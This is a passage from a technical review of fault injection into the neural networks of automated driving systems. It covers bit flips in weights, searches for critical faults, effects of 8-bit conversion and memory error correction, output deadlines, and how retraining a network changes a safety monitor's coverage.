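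The silent errors did no harm for several reasons. Often there is nothing nearby to hit. Production systems of this type also recompute their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. Sensor fusion, which combines the cameras' results with those of a laser scanner, reduces the influence of a single wrong reading. Tracking software keeps an object in the system's model of its surroundings if the network misses it in one image, and the controller smooths out sudden changes.

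Flipping bits is an inefficient way to study these effects because most flips never affect a module's output. Jha and colleagues therefore also overwrote outputs directly, for example by removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. Injecting errors at the interface between modules cannot show how likely they are to occur, but it suits the third premise well because it shows what follows from a wrong output.

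The researchers defined 41 errors of this kind. Injecting one for a single frame at a random moment never caused a hazard, but keeping one in place for 10 to 100 consecutive frames caused a few. In one DriveAV run, the throttle value was wrong for 30 frames, or four seconds at the study's 7.5 frames per second. The car sped up, then braked and recovered. In an Apollo run, a throttle error of the same length occurred when the car had too little room left to stop.

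The same wrong output can also have different effects in different systems. In 43% of simulations, errors in lane classification made Apollo come closer to an obstacle or stray further from the lane centre than it ever did without a fault. DriveAV was much less sensitive to these errors. It has an additional network that detects free road space, so it can find a drivable path even if the lane information is wrong. A tester who had only the lane network could not have predicted this difference.

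### Searching for the errors that do harm

A random campaign that produces no hazards may still have missed dangerous errors. Testing all 41 single-frame errors at each of 2,400 moments in one Apollo scenario would take 98,400 simulations, or 615 days at nine minutes per simulation.

Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI to shorten the search. It uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a system's variables influence one another, trained on runs with and without faults. For each frame of a recorded fault-free run, the tool sets one variable to a wrong value, predicts the car's speed, position and steering one frame later, and then calculates the stopping distance. It lists the error as critical if the safety potential δ was positive before the error and is zero or negative after it.

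The search covered three Apollo scenarios in less than four hours and listed 561 errors as critical. Simulating all of them took about 54 more hours, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard. None of the 5,000 random injections run earlier over several weeks had caused one.

This contrast is stronger evidence about the search than about the safety of random faults. The 561 errors were wrong module outputs, while many of the random injections were bit flips in GPU instructions, most of which never changed an output. Dangerous single-frame errors are also rare. The three scenarios allow 295,200 single-frame errors, of which 460, or about one in 640, were confirmed as dangerous. A random campaign of a few hundred runs could easily miss them all. The true share may be higher, since the search tested only the errors its model predicted to be critical.

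The critical errors occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. They typically occurred when a pedestrian first entered the system's model of its surroundings or when the car began to brake. In one scenario, all the other vehicles were in another lane, and the search found no critical errors. Whether a wrong output is dangerous therefore depends on when it occurs as well as on the output itself, and testing on single images gives little information about when an error would be dangerous.

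The type of output mattered too. Of the critical errors, 24% were in the throttle value, 18% in the controller's input and 15% in the type of obstacle reported after sensor fusion. None were in the type of object reported by the camera network before fusion. A fault-injection campaign that judged that network by its labels would have counted every such mistake as a failure, even though the system tolerated all of them when they lasted a single frame in these scenarios. This does not apply to a corrupted weight, which can produce the same wrong label in frame after frame until tracking no longer helps.

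### Persistent faults in lane keeping

Hegde and colleagues examined persistent faults with a method called TIARA, which tests the network alone and then tests only the worst faults in a simulated car. The network is YOLOP, which Munir also studied. YOLOP marks the lane lines, other software calculates the lane centre from them, and the controller steers towards that centre. The nine scenarios were a straight road, a bend and a vehicle cutting in, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

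The researchers first flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time. They ran the corrupted network on three images per scenario and measured how far the calculated lane centre moved. Faults in 19 consecutive layers did not move it at all. Some of those layers detect other vehicles and drivable road, so a fault there might still hide a car while leaving the lane lines intact.

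In the second step, they injected the 1,000 most damaging faults for each scenario into the network and let the simulated car drive for 23 seconds. The car left its lane twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain. By the researchers' count, the controller compensated for between 99.1% and 99.8% of the faults, even though they had selected the worst ones.

Other measures are less reassuring. In the night scenario with a vehicle cutting in, 66% of the faults raised the peak sideways acceleration to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value. Most faults in the campaign therefore had serious effects if rough steering counts as serious, but almost none did if only lane departures count. Testers who judge the whole vehicle instead of the network still have to choose a criterion.

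The car's low speed of 12 km/h probably helped. At that speed, a heading error of one degree takes about 17 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways, compared with two seconds at 30 m/s. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. They also tested an emergency lane-keeping function at 60 km/h, with the car drifting towards the lane line at 0.3 m/s. The controller should steer back when the car is less than half a metre from the line. With two of the high-impact faults it did not, and the car left the lane. None of the low-impact faults had this effect.

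The offline test was good at separating dangerous faults from harmless ones. The researchers ran 600 faults in the simulated car: 200 that had moved the lane centre a lot, 200 that had moved it a little and 200 that had not moved it. On the straight road in daylight, the largest steering-wheel angles in the three groups were 8.03, 0.41 and 0.40 radians, compared with 0.39 without a fault.

This seems to contradict Ul Haq and colleagues, whose offline test missed most violations, but the tasks were different. Hegde and colleagues measured the same quantity that the controller uses, and compared severe faults with mild ones. Ul Haq and colleagues used an average that ignored direction to predict whether a car would cross a fixed limit after many small errors. An offline test may be able to rank faults by severity but not show that the less severe ones are safe.

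Selecting faults offline also saves computing time. Hegde and colleagues estimate that simulating every fault in the moving car would have taken about 40 to 43 times as long. They calculated this from the average time per run because the exhaustive campaign would have needed more than 260,000 hours.

### Choosing the bits and the moment

The openpilot experiments by Zhao and colleagues make it possible to separate the effect of choosing which bits to corrupt from the effect of choosing when to corrupt them. They used their method, STAFI, on openpilot in the open-source simulator CARLA. Each setting covered four traffic scenarios, and each run simulated up to 60 seconds of driving.

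| Bits flipped | Moment of injection | Safe distance broken | Lane departure | Forward collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Two random sign bits | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Two random sign bits | Dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Two sign bits in the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Two sign bits in the 20 most important weights | Dangerous | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
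| Two bits chosen by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% |
| Two bits chosen by search | Dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% |

The program used simple rules to recognise dangerous moments. For example, it injected an acceleration fault when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and would cover the gap in less than about 2.5 seconds. Each run started with the car 50 m behind at 35 miles per hour, a gap of about 3.2 seconds. The program injected a steering fault when the car was moving fast enough and already close to a lane boundary.

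The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Better timing raised the share of runs with an unsafe following distance from 31% to 42.25% for selected bits, but had no effect for random bits. Timing is probably less important here than in the DriveFI search because the corrupted weights persist, so a fault that occurs too early is still present at the dangerous moment.

The search for damaging bits took place entirely offline, on recorded drives. It began with an importance score for each weight,

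*I* = (*g* × *w*)²

where *w* is the weight and *g* measures how strongly the error in the car's predicted path responds to a small change in *w*. The program kept the 100 weights with the highest scores. It then flipped their bits one at a time and selected the bit that moved the predicted path furthest in a given direction, such as forwards for unwanted acceleration or sideways for unwanted steering. With that bit flipped, it repeated the process to find the second.

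The importance score alone was a poor guide to which faults were hazardous. In 2024, Schmedding and colleagues used it to choose weights for random bit flips, an approach known as Taylor-guided injection. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, flipping sign bits in the top 20 weights led to an unsafe distance in at most 3% of runs, and flipping them in the top 50 never did. Corrupting a weight that is important for the network's average accuracy may not push the car in a dangerous direction.

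Results from a component test can carry over to the moving car when the test's criterion reflects what the system does with the output. Zhao and colleagues measured the predicted path, and Hegde and colleagues measured the lane centre. In both studies, the faults that scored worst offline also did the most damage in simulation. In the openpilot runs, some of the search's advantage over the Taylor-guided method may come from the exponent bits, which only the search could flip. Letting the Taylor-guided method flip them too would show how much of the advantage they explain.

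Developers could set the limit for a component test from the car's free space and the time the rest of the system needs to respond to a drift. If a car has 0.85 m of free space on each side and the response takes two seconds, a persistent heading error at 30 m/s must stay below about 0.8 degrees. Such a limit has a physical justification, unlike the requirement that the network's top label must not change. It would apply only to that speed, lane width and response time, and the fault-injection campaign would have to record the direction of the errors over many consecutive frames.

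How soon a wrong output becomes a hazard depends on the direction of the error. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, faults chosen to steer the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for faults chosen to accelerate it. A car has about a metre of free space to the side and often tens of metres in front. Ul Haq and colleagues allowed 2.7 seconds for a driver to react, which would be too long for the typical fault that steers to the right.

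Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a newer version of openpilot, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights as 16-bit numbers, and found that it was still vulnerable. In two of the scenarios, with faults in bits chosen to cause acceleration, the car broke the safe distance in 35% of runs and left its lane in 50%. It did neither in runs without faults.

### What the simulators leave out

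All of these closed-loop results depend on a simulator. Hegde and colleagues criticise CARLA and similar tools for often oversimplifying the vehicle's dynamics and supporting too few sensors. AVFI, an earlier framework that injects faults into the sensors, actuators and learned components of a simulated driving system, is based on CARLA. Hegde and colleagues chose SCANeR, a commercial simulator used in the car industry, but at least one of their own results also looks unrealistic. They report a peak sideways acceleration of 13.9 m/s² for a car travelling at 12 km/h. Even in a tight turn with a 5 m radius, a car at that speed experiences only about 2.2 m/s², so the peak is probably an artefact.

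Simulated images can also distort the results. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real video that required similar steering, and compared the networks' errors on both. For Autumn and Komanda, the average difference in error was less than 0.7 degrees. For Chauffeur it was 2 degrees, and in a third of the pairs the difference exceeded 2.5 degrees, always because the network did worse on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's violations in the simulator might therefore not occur on a real road.

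Fault injection can reveal a hazard only if the test scenario allows that hazard to occur. In the DriveFI scenarios, no vehicle followed the test car, so unnecessary hard braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Zhao and colleagues searched for faults that make the car accelerate or steer, but not for faults that make it brake. These campaigns therefore did not test Geissler and colleagues' assumption that excess caution does no harm.

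Short runs can also miss hazards. A corrupted weight may persist for a whole journey, but the simulated drives with weight faults lasted 23 to 60 seconds. If a fault is dangerous only on a wet bend, a one-minute drive on a straight, dry road will not reveal the danger.

Hegde and colleagues replaced part of the simulation with real hardware. They ran YOLOP on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles and the controller on a separate real-time machine, while SCANeR still simulated the car, camera and road. They tested five high-impact and five low-impact faults. The car left its lane twice, as it had in the pure simulation, although with high-impact faults the steering movements were somewhat larger. This suggests that the network and controller behave much the same on real computers. The test does not validate the simulated images or vehicle model, and software still injected the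 faults as bit flips.

More realistic simulation also takes longer, which limits how many faults testers can try. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes for a single scenario on a desktop computer. At that speed, the 9,604 runs needed for a margin of error of one percentage point would take 133 to 200 days on one machine.

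## What changes when the tested component is built into a system

Engineers often run a fault-injection campaign before the network has its final form. Developers then convert the network to a number format with fewer bits, compile it for another chip and connect it to cameras, other programs and a controller. Each of these steps can make the fourth premise false, namely that the component behaves in the system as it did alone.

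### Differences between the tested and the installed network

A campaign on an isolated network leaves at least seven gaps.

- Number format and compiler: conversion changes which bits exist, what each bit is worth and where it lies in memory. A list of dangerous bits from the original network may describe bits that the product doesn't have.
- Hardware: another chip has other circuits, fault rates and protection. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that fault rates measured on programmable chips do not directly translate to finished accelerators. In a programmable chip, for example, a flip in the configuration memory can change the circuit itself.
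- Input preparation and output processing: an object detector's software typically discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, say 0.5. If a flip turns the threshold into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the car detects nothing, although the network's own output is perfect.
- Deadlines: an offline test waits for the answer. In a moving car, a correct answer that arrives too late is a failure.
- Shared memory: other programs compete with the network for memory access and can slow it down. A defective program may also overwrite thousands of weights at once, which no single-flip fault model includes.
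- Restarts: testers normally restore the weights after each injected fault, but a product may run for days and accumulate flips. A restart clears them from main memory, unless the stored copy is corrupt too. It also takes time, and a car at 30 m/s covers 60 m during a two-second restart.
- Updates: new weights or a new version of the runtime, the software that executes the network, can undo any of the earlier results.

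Some of these gaps make the component result too pessimistic. Error-correcting memory may repair the very flips that did the damage in the campaign.

### Reusing a 32-bit campaign for an 8-bit network

Suppose a team tests a 32-bit PyTorch network and finds that it tolerates 98% of bit flips. The product will run an 8-bit version on an accelerator, and the team wants to reuse the result.

The conversion typically has three steps. The first removes batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's output. If it multiplies the output by γ and divides it by √σ, the converter can build both into the weights beforehand:

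*ŵ* = (γ / √σ) × *w*

It adjusts the biases, the constants added to each sum, in a similar way. The second step replaces the weights with 8-bit integers and the biases with 32-bit integers. In the third step, a compiler arranges these numbers in memory and generates the accelerator's instructions.

In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe tested a network before and after converting it from 32-bit to 8-bit parameters. The network assigns each pixel of a road image to one of six classes. They used TensorFlow, but the number formats are the same as in PyTorch. They injected 155,000 single bit flips into the 32-bit parameters, repeated the campaign on the 8-bit version and measured how many pixels changed class in ten test images.

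The first conversion step alone changed the results. In the 32-bit network, the γs were the most sensitive parameters. Most were between 0.1 and 2, and flipping the top exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 produces NaN. Merging the γs into the weights removed this danger, and faults in the deepest layers then caused no errors. But the biases became more sensitive, because merging pushed many of them above 1.

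The integer format then reversed part of the sensitivity ranking. The network has an encoder, which condenses the image, and a decoder, which expands the result to full size. In floating point, the decoder's biases were more sensitive than the encoder's, but in the integer version the encoder's were more sensitive. Bit flips in the 8-bit weights had little effect outside the first layer.

After conversion, the deepest layers were still insensitive, and the early layers were still the most sensitive to weight faults. One reason is that this network has shortcuts that carry early results directly to later layers, and conversion doesn't remove them.

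The last layer shows why some results carry over between the 32-bit floating-point version and the 8-bit integer version. It has one bias per class. If a bit flip makes a bias hugely positive, every pixel gets that class, and if it makes the bias hugely negative, no pixel does. The average damage depends on how common each class is in the images. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated from the class frequencies that such a flip should change 37.3% of pixels in the 32-bit version and 37.1% in the 8-bit version. They measured 34% and 37.6%. But flipping the sign bit of the same biases had little effect in the floating-point version and changed 88% of pixels in the integer version.

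A finding may still hold after conversion if it depends on the network's structure or the images, but it won't if it depends on the number format.

| Result for the 32-bit network | Valid for the 8-bit version? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers matter little, early layers a lot | Possibly | Check with a small sample in each layer |
| Ranking of parameter types, such as weights and biases | No | Rerun, including biases and scale factors |
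| The top exponent bit is the most dangerous | No, because the integers have no exponent | Rerun for every bit position |
| NaN and infinity reveal some of the errors | No, because integers cannot represent them | Find out which errors are now silent |
| Limits for range checks | No | Derive them again from the converted network |
| 98% of flips tolerated | No | Rerun on the compiled network |
| Failure rate per hour | No | Recalculate from the new failure share and the new chip's fault rates |

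The failure rate per hour would change even if the share of bit flips that cause a failure did not. For on-chip memory at ground level, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a neutron flips a given bit in a nanosecond. For ten million 32-bit weights, that comes to about 1.5 million flips per billion hours. With 8-bit weights there would be a quarter as many flips, and with error correction almost none would reach the network.

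The compiler can also change the result without changing the network. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) tested three small classifiers of satellite images on an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller. They used a debugger to flip bits in the weights of the compiled program and let the flips accumulate until an answer changed. They stored 4-bit weights either one per byte or packed two per byte. The unpacked networks withstood more flips because half the bits in each byte carried no information.

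Guimarães and colleagues conclude that packing severely degrades reliability. But the unpacked weights take up twice as much memory, so particles will flip twice as many of their bits per hour. Schirmeier and colleagues warn about this dilution, which could account for much or all of the difference. Flips in the unused bits also often crashed the program. A fair comparison would count both silent errors and crashes per hour.

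The experiment gives a second reason not to reuse bit rankings. In these networks, low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, and sign-bit flips in the 8-bit versions tended to cause crashes. In the segmentation network, high-order bits of the biases caused most of the damage. Both networks used integers, so which bits are dangerous can differ even between two integer implementations. In both, the first layers were the most sensitive.

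None of these tests covers the accelerator's circuits. The 8-bit segmentation network ran in TensorFlow Lite, so its tests corrupted stored parameters but nothing in a multiplier or scheduler. The team would still need to inject faults at the circuit level for the chip it has chosen.

### An accelerator inside a simulated chip

Engineers can test an accelerator together with its driver before either is finished. Nabil, Saied and colleagues describe one such method in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* (DVCon Europe, 2025). They loaded the circuit design of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, into an emulator, a large machine that reproduces a chip's circuits. A virtual processor on an ordinary computer ran Linux, the accelerator's driver and Nvidia's runtime software. The accelerator classified CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet18 network.

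According to conference slides by Makram, Nabil and colleagues, engineers used a safety-analysis tool to select 1,500 signals and registers in the accelerator to corrupt. They injected faults by holding selected signals at 0 or 1 during a run. The reported loss of accuracy was about 10% with one fault at a time and 95% with 32 faults at once.

"Accuracy" here probably means the share of results that match the fault-free run. In the usual sense, a loss of 95% would leave the network worse than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. If each fault has a 10% chance of changing a result, 32 independent faults will change 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, of results. The measured 95% is close to this, so it is not evidence that the faults reinforced one another, although Nabil and colleagues describe the accelerator as increasingly susceptible.

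A smaller example in the same paper shows more clearly what testing with the driver adds. The engineers injected 82 faults into a controller for a serial connection. A checksum in the driver detected 48.7% of them and a time limit detected 44%. Together they detected 91.4%, almost the sum of the two, so they must have caught largely different faults. Faults that block a transfer leave no wrong data for a checksum to detect. A campaign that only compares a network's outputs would likewise miss faults that prevent the network's output from arriving.

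The method is fast for its level of detail. Makram and colleagues estimate that a campaign of 1,000 faults takes one day, compared with two weeks if the emulator has to reproduce the whole chip. One classification still takes 84 seconds, about 2,500 times as long as on a programmable chip, though using a programmable chip requires manual changes to the design. The engineers work for Siemens, which sells the emulator and the analysis tool, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study accounts for the hardware and driver software, but the simulated chip was not connected to a vehicle, so the results don't show whether a wrong label would lead to a hazard.

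### Memory error correction and double flips

Many computers protect their main memory with a code that corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. A common version adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word. The memory controller calculates these bits when it writes the word, then recalculates them when it reads the word and compares the two sets.

The code works because any two valid 72-bit patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored pattern is one bit away from the correct pattern and at least three away from every other valid one, so the controller can restore it. If two bits flip, the pattern is two bits away from the correct one and may be equally close to others, so the controller can detect the error but can't determine which bits to change. Three flips can leave the pattern one bit away from a valid but wrong pattern, and the controller will then change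 the word to that wrong pattern without a warning.

Where a platform's memory uses the standard error-correcting code (ECC), it corrects a single flipped bit in a stored weight before the weight reaches the network, so a campaign that injects single flips into weights tests faults that the network never receives. Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits for this reason. They write that double flips evade correction by the standard code, and also that their faults are consistent with "ECC-detectable fault models". Both statements can be true because the code detects a double flip but cannot correct it, and what happens after detection depends on the platform.

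If the platform only records an error in the weights and continues, the network computes with the corrupted weights and the fault-injection results apply. If the platform stops the program, the car gets no output instead of a wrong one, and safety depends on whatever takes over. If it reloads the weights from a clean copy, the car may lose only a few frames.

*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) documents how data-centre GPUs react to memory errors. When an Nvidia A100 detects a double-bit error, it tries to replace the damaged row of memory with a spare one. This worked half the time. When the replacement failed, the GPU contained the error in 43% of cases by ending the affected programs and taking the faulty memory page out of use. In another 46%, the GPU stopped working until someone reset it. Computers in cars may react differently, but on hardware like the A100 a double-bit error would more often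 interrupt the network than steer the car off the road.

All of this applies only if both flips are in the same word, because otherwise the memory corrects both. A 64-bit word holds two 32-bit weights, so ten million weights fill five million words. If two bits flip at random, the chance that they share a word is about one in five million. The double flips that the memory cannot correct therefore occur mostly when a single event disturbs neighbouring bits.

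The search by Zhao and colleagues can select two bits from different memory words. A memory with this error-correcting code would repair both, so that pair could not cause the hazards seen in the experiment. The high collision rates therefore apply to a platform without error correction, or to pairs that happen to lie in the same word. Repeating the search with only same-word pairs would show how much of the danger remains.

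A single flip can still corrupt a weight once the accelerator has copied it into a buffer without error correction. Single flips can also add up in main memory if the same word goes unread for long, so many systems read through the memory at intervals and write back corrected words. A component campaign can't reflect any of this until someone has chosen the platform and its settings.

### Late outputs and faults on a real driving computer

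A network with no bit errors can still endanger a car if its output comes too late. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, connected a driving computer to a simulated car and found that processing took more than 100 milliseconds when a frame contained over 40 objects. At ten frames a second, the next frame arrives before that processing finishes. A busy junction could therefore overload the system, and a test on recorded images would not show this if it waited for each output before sending the next image.

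Deadlines also limit what a system can do about a detected error. Suppose an inference takes 60 milliseconds and a car's controller needs the result within 100. If a check finds an error and the program repeats the calculation, the correct result arrives after 120 milliseconds. The fault would count as handled in a component campaign, although the car has lost a frame.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used the same test bench. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on an Nvidia Jetson, the type of computer a vehicle would carry, while the CARLA simulator supplies the road and the camera images. The experimenters can delay or drop camera frames, shift a camera's assumed position, and flip bits in processor and GPU registers with LLFI and NVBitFI.

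The main driving system had separate modules for perception, planning and control. This table shows the share of drives it completed successfully in the original ADDT tests as the experimenters dropped more frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

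When it lost 10% of frames, or about one image a second, the system still followed a vehicle fairly well but failed in almost half of its overtaking attempts. The acceptable number of late or missing outputs therefore depends on the manoeuvre, so a single limit for the network would be too strict for following or too loose for overtaking.

Bit flips in the control software did the most harm, followed by those in planning. Flips in perception did the least because later software often masked them. Yu, Yuan and colleagues report a success rate of 90.67% with one fault in the control software and 66.90% with five. A campaign on the perception network alone would therefore have tested the module where these flips did the least harm. The ranking applies to brief flips in registers and might differ for a corrupted weight.

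FaultGene automates the preparation of such tests. A language model receives a traffic scenario and a fault description and writes a new scenario intended to bring out the fault's effects. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 scenario-fault combinations and evaluated it on 200 others. For the modular system, about 89% of the generated tests compiled and ran, compared with 55% from a model without this training. The generated tests reproduced the order of the manoeuvres and modules but not the exact rates. With 10% of frames lost, for example, overtaking succeeded in 62.33% of drives instead of 54.58%. This agreement does not independently confirm the ADDT results, because the training rewarded scenarios that resembled ADDT's.

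The researchers estimate that their method cuts the time to prepare a fault type from twelve hours to ten minutes. Each drive still takes 12 minutes, including setup, so running 1,000 drives still takes 200 hours. The method also does not yet use timing measurements to generate tests, so it may miss scenarios in which a fault causes harm mainly by delaying an output.

### Why engineers still test the component alone

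At 12 minutes per drive, the 9,604 runs needed for a margin of error of one percentage point would take 80 days on one test bench. TreeFI reached that margin for ResNet8, at a higher confidence level, in 28 minutes. FaultGene's example campaign has 1,000 drives for 20 fault types, or 50 per type. If all 50 drives for one type succeeded, the true failure rate for that type could still be as high as about 6%.

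Component tests are also easier to repeat. Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of fault and scenario 20 times because their simulation varied from run to run. With a fixed image and a deterministic network, one run shows what a fault does, and engineers can repeat that run exactly after a repair.

Component tests can reach situations that a system test rarely produces. To test a bit flip at the moment a child appears between parked cars in low sun, a component tester needs only the image, while a system tester has to build the scenario and inject the fault at the right frame. Other software in the system may then mask the network's mistake, which still matters because a later update could remove whatever masked it. A component test that finds a weakness also shows where in the network it is. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could not have learned from a simulated collision that the γs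 were the most sensitive parameters.

These are good reasons to run most injections on the component, provided it is the compiled network in its final number format. Integrated tests are still needed, but it seems best to run only a few and aim each at a particular gap, such as a double-bit memory error during overtaking or a frame with more than 40 objects. The component's developer can help by recording the number format, chip, memory protection and deadline for which the results hold. The system's builder then has to check these assumptions of use.

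## Monitors and backup channels

A wrong network output does no harm if another part of the system catches it in time. In many driving systems, a neural network does the difficult work and a simpler monitor checks the result. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) calls these the primary channel and the safety channel. The Simplex architecture, an older version of this design, switches from an advanced controller to a simple, trusted one when the advanced one has difficulty. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits Seto and colleagues and Sha with the idea, and Phan and colleagues with extending it to neural controllers.

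The reaction to an alarm depends on the product. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) lists three options. A fail-safe car makes a controlled stop, a fail-operational one switches to a backup, and a fail-degraded one slows down, keeps more distance and asks the driver to take over.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) argues that a monitor's miss rate depends on what the monitor is checking. This undermines a plan that the paper calls "illusory". Engineers can verify a simple monitor thoroughly, and they would like to do so only once, however often the network changes, and then multiply the rate of dangerous network failures by the monitor's miss rate to get the accident rate.

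### The miss rate that matters

The probability of an uncaught failure is

P(uncaught failure) = P(component fails) × P(monitor misses | component fails)

The second factor is how often the monitor misses this component's failures in the situations where they occur. This miss rate can differ greatly from an average measured on a different mixture of failures.

Suppose engineers inject faults into a network until they have 1,000 failures. Of these, 950 are gross, such as a distance of 10³⁰ metres, and 50 are subtle, such as 60 metres instead of 30. The monitor catches all the gross failures and 80% of the subtle ones, 990 in total, so its coverage is 99%. The engineers then add range limiting to the network, which removes the gross failures. The same monitor now catches 40 of the remaining 50, so its coverage has dropped to 80%.

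The number of uncaught failures is 10 with or without range limiting. Range limiting cuts the network's failures to a twentieth, but it removes only failures that the monitor would have caught anyway. The car would make fewer emergency stops but be no better protected. If the network originally failed at 1,000 FIT, the rate of uncaught failures is 10 FIT in both cases. A team that multiplies the new failure rate of 50 FIT by the old miss rate of 1% would get 0.5 FIT, which is twenty times too low.

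Range limiting could even increase the number of uncaught failures, since a value cut down to the limit is still wrong. If 40 of the 950 gross failures became subtle ones instead of disappearing, there would be 90 subtle failures, and the monitor would miss 18 of them. The network would fail 11 times less often, but uncaught failures would rise by 80%.

### How difficult situations link the two failures

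*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses this problem in general. A system is asymmetric if one part does the work and another only checks it, and symmetric if several versions of a program do the same work and vote. Experiments and theory from the 1980s had already shown that independently written versions do not fail independently. Popov and Strigini argue that checkers are just as hard to assess, although engineers still tended to trust them because a checker is simpler than the program it checks and seems unlikely to make the same mistakes.

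Their model starts with a demand *x*, one occasion on which the system must respond, including its inputs and stored data. *Q*(*x*) is the probability of that demand. A fault turns the primary program into a slightly different one, so the possible faults define a population of programs. The difficulty θ(*x*) is the probability that a program drawn from this population fails on *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the probability that the checker catches such a failure. Then

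P(uncaught failure) = Σ *Q*(*x*) θ(*x*) (1 − *C*(*x*)) = *P* × (1 − *C̄*) − Cov(θ, *C*)

where *P* is the program's average failure probability and *C̄* is the average of *C*(*x*) over all demands. The covariance is negative if the checker tends to do badly on the demands that are difficult for the program. Subtracting a negative number adds to the uncaught failures.

For example, suppose 90% of the images a car processes show clear weather and 10% show fog. The network fails on 0.1% of clear images and 2% of foggy ones, and the monitor catches 99% of the failures in clear weather but only 70% in fog. In a million images, the monitor misses 9 of the 900 failures in clear weather and 600 of the 2,000 in fog, or 609 in total. Averaging the monitor's coverage over all images gives 96.1%, and applying the corresponding 3.9% miss rate to the 2,900 failures predicts only 113 misses. The true coverage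 is 79%, because most of the failures happen in fog, where the monitor catches a smaller share of them.

The covariance can also be positive. A monitor with a laser scanner may work best at night, when a camera works worst, and the product of the averages would then overestimate the danger. Popov and Strigini point out that engineers generally don't know the sign of the covariance in advance, so this product is not a safe upper limit. They also write that a checker's coverage cannot be defined without assuming a primary program or a distribution of such programs.

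### What fault injection can show about a monitor

Popov and Strigini compare two uses of fault injection. In one, experimenters measure how well a checker catches faults caused by radiation. They can expose the computer to a stronger beam with the same mix of particles and the same distribution across the chip. Faults become more frequent, but there is no reason to expect the checker to catch a different share of them, unless the beam is so strong that a second fault arrives before the system has dealt with the first.

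This justification doesn't apply to software injection, because the experimenter chooses where the bits flip. If a campaign leaves out GPU scheduler faults that corrupt a whole block of values, it measures the monitor's coverage on the wrong mixture of failures.

Popov and Strigini consider fault injection untrustworthy for measuring how well a checker catches design faults. A checker's chance of catching injected design faults may be unrelated to its chance of catching real ones. Even a ranking of products based on fault injection could be wrong, since the best product might have the worst set of artificially damaged versions. A neural network's weaknesses from training are design faults, so a monitor that catches 99% of the effects of bit flips may do much worse on the intact network's mistakes. Fault injection is still useful for finding bugs in the monitor.

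Terrosi and colleagues tested the dependence on the primary directly. They trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it during training. They did not inject faults. The monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software to trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed each drive and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

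In normal traffic without the monitor, the network's second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and its fifth version 0.29 times. The same monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Averaged over all traffic levels, an estimate that assumed unchanged monitor coverage would have put the accident rate 39% too low.

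These cars were absurdly unsafe, and the researchers present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result still shows that engineers must remeasure a monitor's coverage after retraining the network. Popov's keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the relevance of asymmetric systems to vehicle monitors as work in progress.

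### A detector for bit flips

The worked example has a close parallel in a detector developed in Turin. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, designed it for convolutional networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. The detector works in two phases:

1. After each convolutional layer, it adds up the layer's outputs. If the sum is more than six standard deviations above the normal average, it stops the inference.
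2. At the end, it compares the scores of the two top labels. If they are close, it runs a set of stored test images through the network and raises an alarm if any answer differs from the fault-free one.

Turco and colleagues injected 4,160 permanent faults into the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and tested the detector on CIFAR-10 images. They call an inference critical if a fault changes its top label, and they call a fault dangerous if it causes at least one critical inference.

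| Test images in phase 2 | Critical inferences caught | Dangerous faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (phase 1 only) | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

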